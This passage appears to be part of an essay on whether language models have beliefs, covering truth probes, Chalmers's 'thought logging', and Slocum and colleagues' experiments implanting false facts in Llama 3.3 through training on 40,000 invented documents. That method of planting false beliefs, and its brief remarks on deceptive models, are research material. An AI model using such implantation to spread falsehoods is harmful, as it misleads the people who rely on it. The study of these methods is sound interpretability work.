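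They propose four requirements, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- Accuracy. On questions where the model ought to know the answer, what we decode should mostly be true. Otherwise it couldn't help to explain why the model does so well.
- Coherence. If we decode "true" for a sentence, we should decode "false" for its negation and "true" for a paraphrase. The method should also work for combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was French".
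- Uniformity. The same way of decoding should work for cities, numbers and any other subject.
- Use. The model should rely on the representation, as it would on a belief, in working out what to write.

The failures of earlier probes show why the first two are not enough. Azaria and Mitchell trained probes for accuracy alone, on sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France", and the probes scored well. Herrmann and Levinstein noticed that none of the sentences contained a negation. When they added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even when they trained the probes on other negated sentences.

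This could happen if a probe detected only whether the things a sentence mentions belong together. It would answer "true" for Paris and France whether or not the sentence contained "not". If it classified 85% of the affirmative sentences correctly, it would classify only 15% of their negations correctly, and it would score 50% on an equal mixture. We could not distinguish truth from association using only the original sentences, just as we could not distinguish shirts from hangers using only the shop photographs.

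Burns and colleagues relied on a form of coherence instead. Their method looks for a quantity p that behaves like a probability, so that for any sentence A,

p(A) + p(not A) = 1.

This method has the advantage that nobody needs to know which sentences are true. But many properties other than truth also fit the equation. Truth in a particular novel fits it if the novel settles every question, and being believed by most Westerners nearly fits it. Herrmann and Levinstein report that the method also gave unreliable results when they rephrased sentences with negations.

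There is some evidence against uniformity too. Marks and Tegmark found that the direction in a model's activity that separated true from false statements could differ even between affirmative and negative statements about cities. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that uniformity is partly for our convenience. A model that tracked truth differently for each subject would still have beliefs in some sense, but it would have no single representation of truth for us to find.

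To test whether a model uses the state that supposedly marks "umbrellas keep people dry" as true, we can edit that state and ask the model what to take outside when it rains. If it now recommends a newspaper, it was presumably relying on that state. But more true beliefs would help both an honest model and a deceptive one, even though the two would write different things, so in general we can't test for use without some idea of the model's goals.

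The four requirements don't cover how a belief should change when new evidence arrives. Herrmann and Levinstein discuss this question but leave it open, partly because researchers had hardly begun to compare what a model represents at different times.

### How deeply a model holds an implanted fact

Another approach is to deliberately give a model a false belief and see what follows from it. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (*Believe It or Not*, 2025) implanted 24 false facts, mostly one at a time, in a version of Llama 3.3. Some were plausible recent events, such as a golfer's refusal to join a new league. Others were technical falsehoods that might fool a casual reader. The most extreme contradicted basic knowledge, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

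The researchers compared three ways of implanting a fact in a model. The first was to state it persuasively in the prompt, using the best of 20 versions. The second was to alter the weights that link, say, cake baking with 350°F so that they linked it with 450°F instead. The third was to train the model further on 40,000 invented documents (news articles, textbooks and so on) in which the fact was true, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

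Slocum and colleagues then measured what they call belief depth, which has three parts. The first is whether the model uses the fact in tasks that don't mention it. A model that believes cakes bake at 450°F should write that temperature into the code for a smart oven, and allow for hotter ovens when estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. The second is whether the belief survives a challenge. The researchers told the model it had just learned something false and asked it to answer from first principles, asked it to find errors in a text that assumed the fact, and had another language model argue against the fact for four turns. The third is whether the model's internal activity for the false fact resembles its activity for things that are true.

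Inserting a fact by altering particular weights worked badly on almost every test. Models that got the fact from a prompt used it in related tasks but often dropped it when challenged. Models trained on documents used their facts widely and usually defended them, except for the most absurd ones. Having these models reason for longer, up to about 1,200 tokens, made almost no difference. When the researchers told a model to *pretend* that a fact was true, it answered accordingly until they asked it to examine its reasoning. So the models trained on documents were probably not just pretending.

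A standard truth probe, trained on 200 general-knowledge questions, classed most implanted facts as true whether they came from prompts or from documents, so it did not detect the difference that the challenges had revealed. The researchers then ran a harder test on a smaller model. They implanted 20 true facts and 20 false ones, added 20 facts that they had not implanted, and trained each probe to separate true from false on 59 of the 60 before testing it on the one left out. These probes identified most of the false facts. They classed as true only the most plausible ones implanted through documents: all of the events dated after the model's original training data ended, and three of the five earlier events.

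A state that differs from other beliefs may still be a belief. Slocum and colleagues examined what one of these probes was detecting and found features connected with hypothetical situations, which might indicate that the model treated the claims as suppositions. But they also found features connected with how normal a text was. The invented documents contained more expressions of surprise than ordinary web pages, and the probe may have relied on this difference.

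The robustness test also has a weakness as evidence for belief. Beliefs should respond to evidence, yet a model scores highly on this test by continuing to assert a falsehood when given good arguments against it. This may be reasonable, since the model was trained on 40,000 documents that support the falsehood, and a person who had read them might not change their mind either. To tell stubbornness from a reasonable assessment of the evidence, we would need to vary the quality of the evidence and see whether the model's confidence changed with it. Training worked about equally well whether or not the documents credited the claims to prestigious people and institutions, which is some evidence that the model's confidence wouldn't change.

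### Keeping a log of thoughts

In each of these experiments, the researchers look for a belief they already have in mind. A more ambitious aim is to list whatever a system believes and wants. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, calls this "thought logging". For a chess program, a log might record that its goal is to win, that it assigns a probability of 0.8 to winning if it moves its queen to f8, and that it therefore adopts the goal of making that move.

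Chalmers thinks it isn't enough to know which concepts are active. If a network's states for "kill" and "humans" are both active, it might be representing the instruction to kill humans or the instruction not to. Even knowing the complete proposition isn't enough, since it matters whether the system believes that a war has begun or wants one to begin.

His project descends from a problem that David Lewis posed in 1974, which was how to work out what a man called Karl believes, wants and means from all the physical facts about him. For Karl this was only a thought experiment, but for a neural network we have nearly all the facts about what it computes. We still lack a theory for getting from those facts to beliefs. Most existing theories rely on information (what a state correlates with), on use (what it goes on to cause), or on both. Probing relies on information, and intervention relies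 on use.

Chalmers explains why none of the current methods comes close to producing a log. In one experiment, researchers found the part of a network that mattered most for completing "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and edited it so that the answer became "Rome". The model then advised people to fly to Rome to see the tower. But it didn't complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". A person who believed the tower was in Rome would make the connection in both directions.

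Probes need examples whose truth we already know, and somebody has to choose the propositions in advance. With sparse autoencoders, which Karne used to compare the two Serbian alphabets, nobody chooses the features in advance. One sparse autoencoder found 34 million features in a version of Claude, with about 100 active at a time. But these features mostly correspond to concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and a list of active concepts doesn't show how they fit together. Feng and colleagues made some progress by finding how a model binds a name to a country, which let them read off that Greg lives in Italy, but so far this works only for a few kinds of statement chosen in advance. A model's written reasoning comes in complete sentences, but it is often wrong or incomplete about what led to the answer.

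Goals are even harder to identify. Probing works for belief-like states because we can check them against the world, but we have no similar list of right answers for a network's goals. A log without goals would leave out half of what an intentional explanation requires.

Chalmers avoids some disputes by defining a broader class of "generalised" attitudes, which don't require a mind. Even a thermostat has the generalised goal of reaching a certain temperature. This definition may suit engineers who want to predict what a system will do, but a successful log of such attitudes wouldn't settle whether the system has beliefs in a sense that thermostats don't. Chalmers treats that question as a further project. He also suspects that "belief" covers several notions and that part of the disagreement is therefore about words.

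### Does the mechanism replace the belief?

One view is that if researchers eventually trace every step from a question to a model's answer, their explanation will make talk of belief unnecessary. It would cover the model's mistakes as well as its successes, and predict unusual cases where attributing a belief gives only a rough guide. Chalmers himself accepts that an explanation of a system's algorithm will often predict better than one that mentions its attitudes. For the Othello network, we could write out each local rule as an operation on numbers and never mention discs. Saying that certain numbers "stand for" a black disc on E6 would then be a convenient shorthand, like saying that a thermostat wants the room warmer.

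The other view is that the mechanism shows what the belief consists of. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) uses David Marr's three levels for explaining a machine that processes information: what it computes and why, what representations and procedure it uses, and how its physical parts carry out the procedure. Explanations at different levels don't compete, so learning how a calculator's circuits work gives us no reason to deny that it adds. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that a good explanation of a network describes computations over the representations it has learned. If so, the mechanism that researchers hope to find will already include states that stand for things.

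The impossible Othello positions support this second view. Without referring to the board, we can still calculate what the network will predict after each of the 1,000 edits, but we can't explain why nearly every prediction is a move that would be legal on a board nobody described to the network. Chalmers makes a similar point about attitudes in general, and adds that a purely algorithmic explanation may not give the system's reasons.

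This reply works only if the mechanism contains something that plays the belief's role. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish an explanation that gives the same outputs as a network from one that also matches its internal steps. If beliefs are inner states, an intentional explanation has to match the internal steps too, so discoveries about those steps can show it to be false. In the Othello network, researchers found the state that represents the board, and the local rules help to show how the network produces it. In Block's lookup table, we would find only stored replies, which would count against the belief on this view, but not on the dispositional one.

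Slocum and colleagues' model used an inverse cube law of gravity to solve physics problems, but when they asked it to criticise a text that stated the law, it correctly identified the law as false. If one internal state affects both tasks, the model may have a belief about gravity that it gives up when asked the right question. If each task draws on a separate state, then no single state is the belief that gravity follows an inverse cube law, and two mechanisms would explain what we had attributed to one belief.
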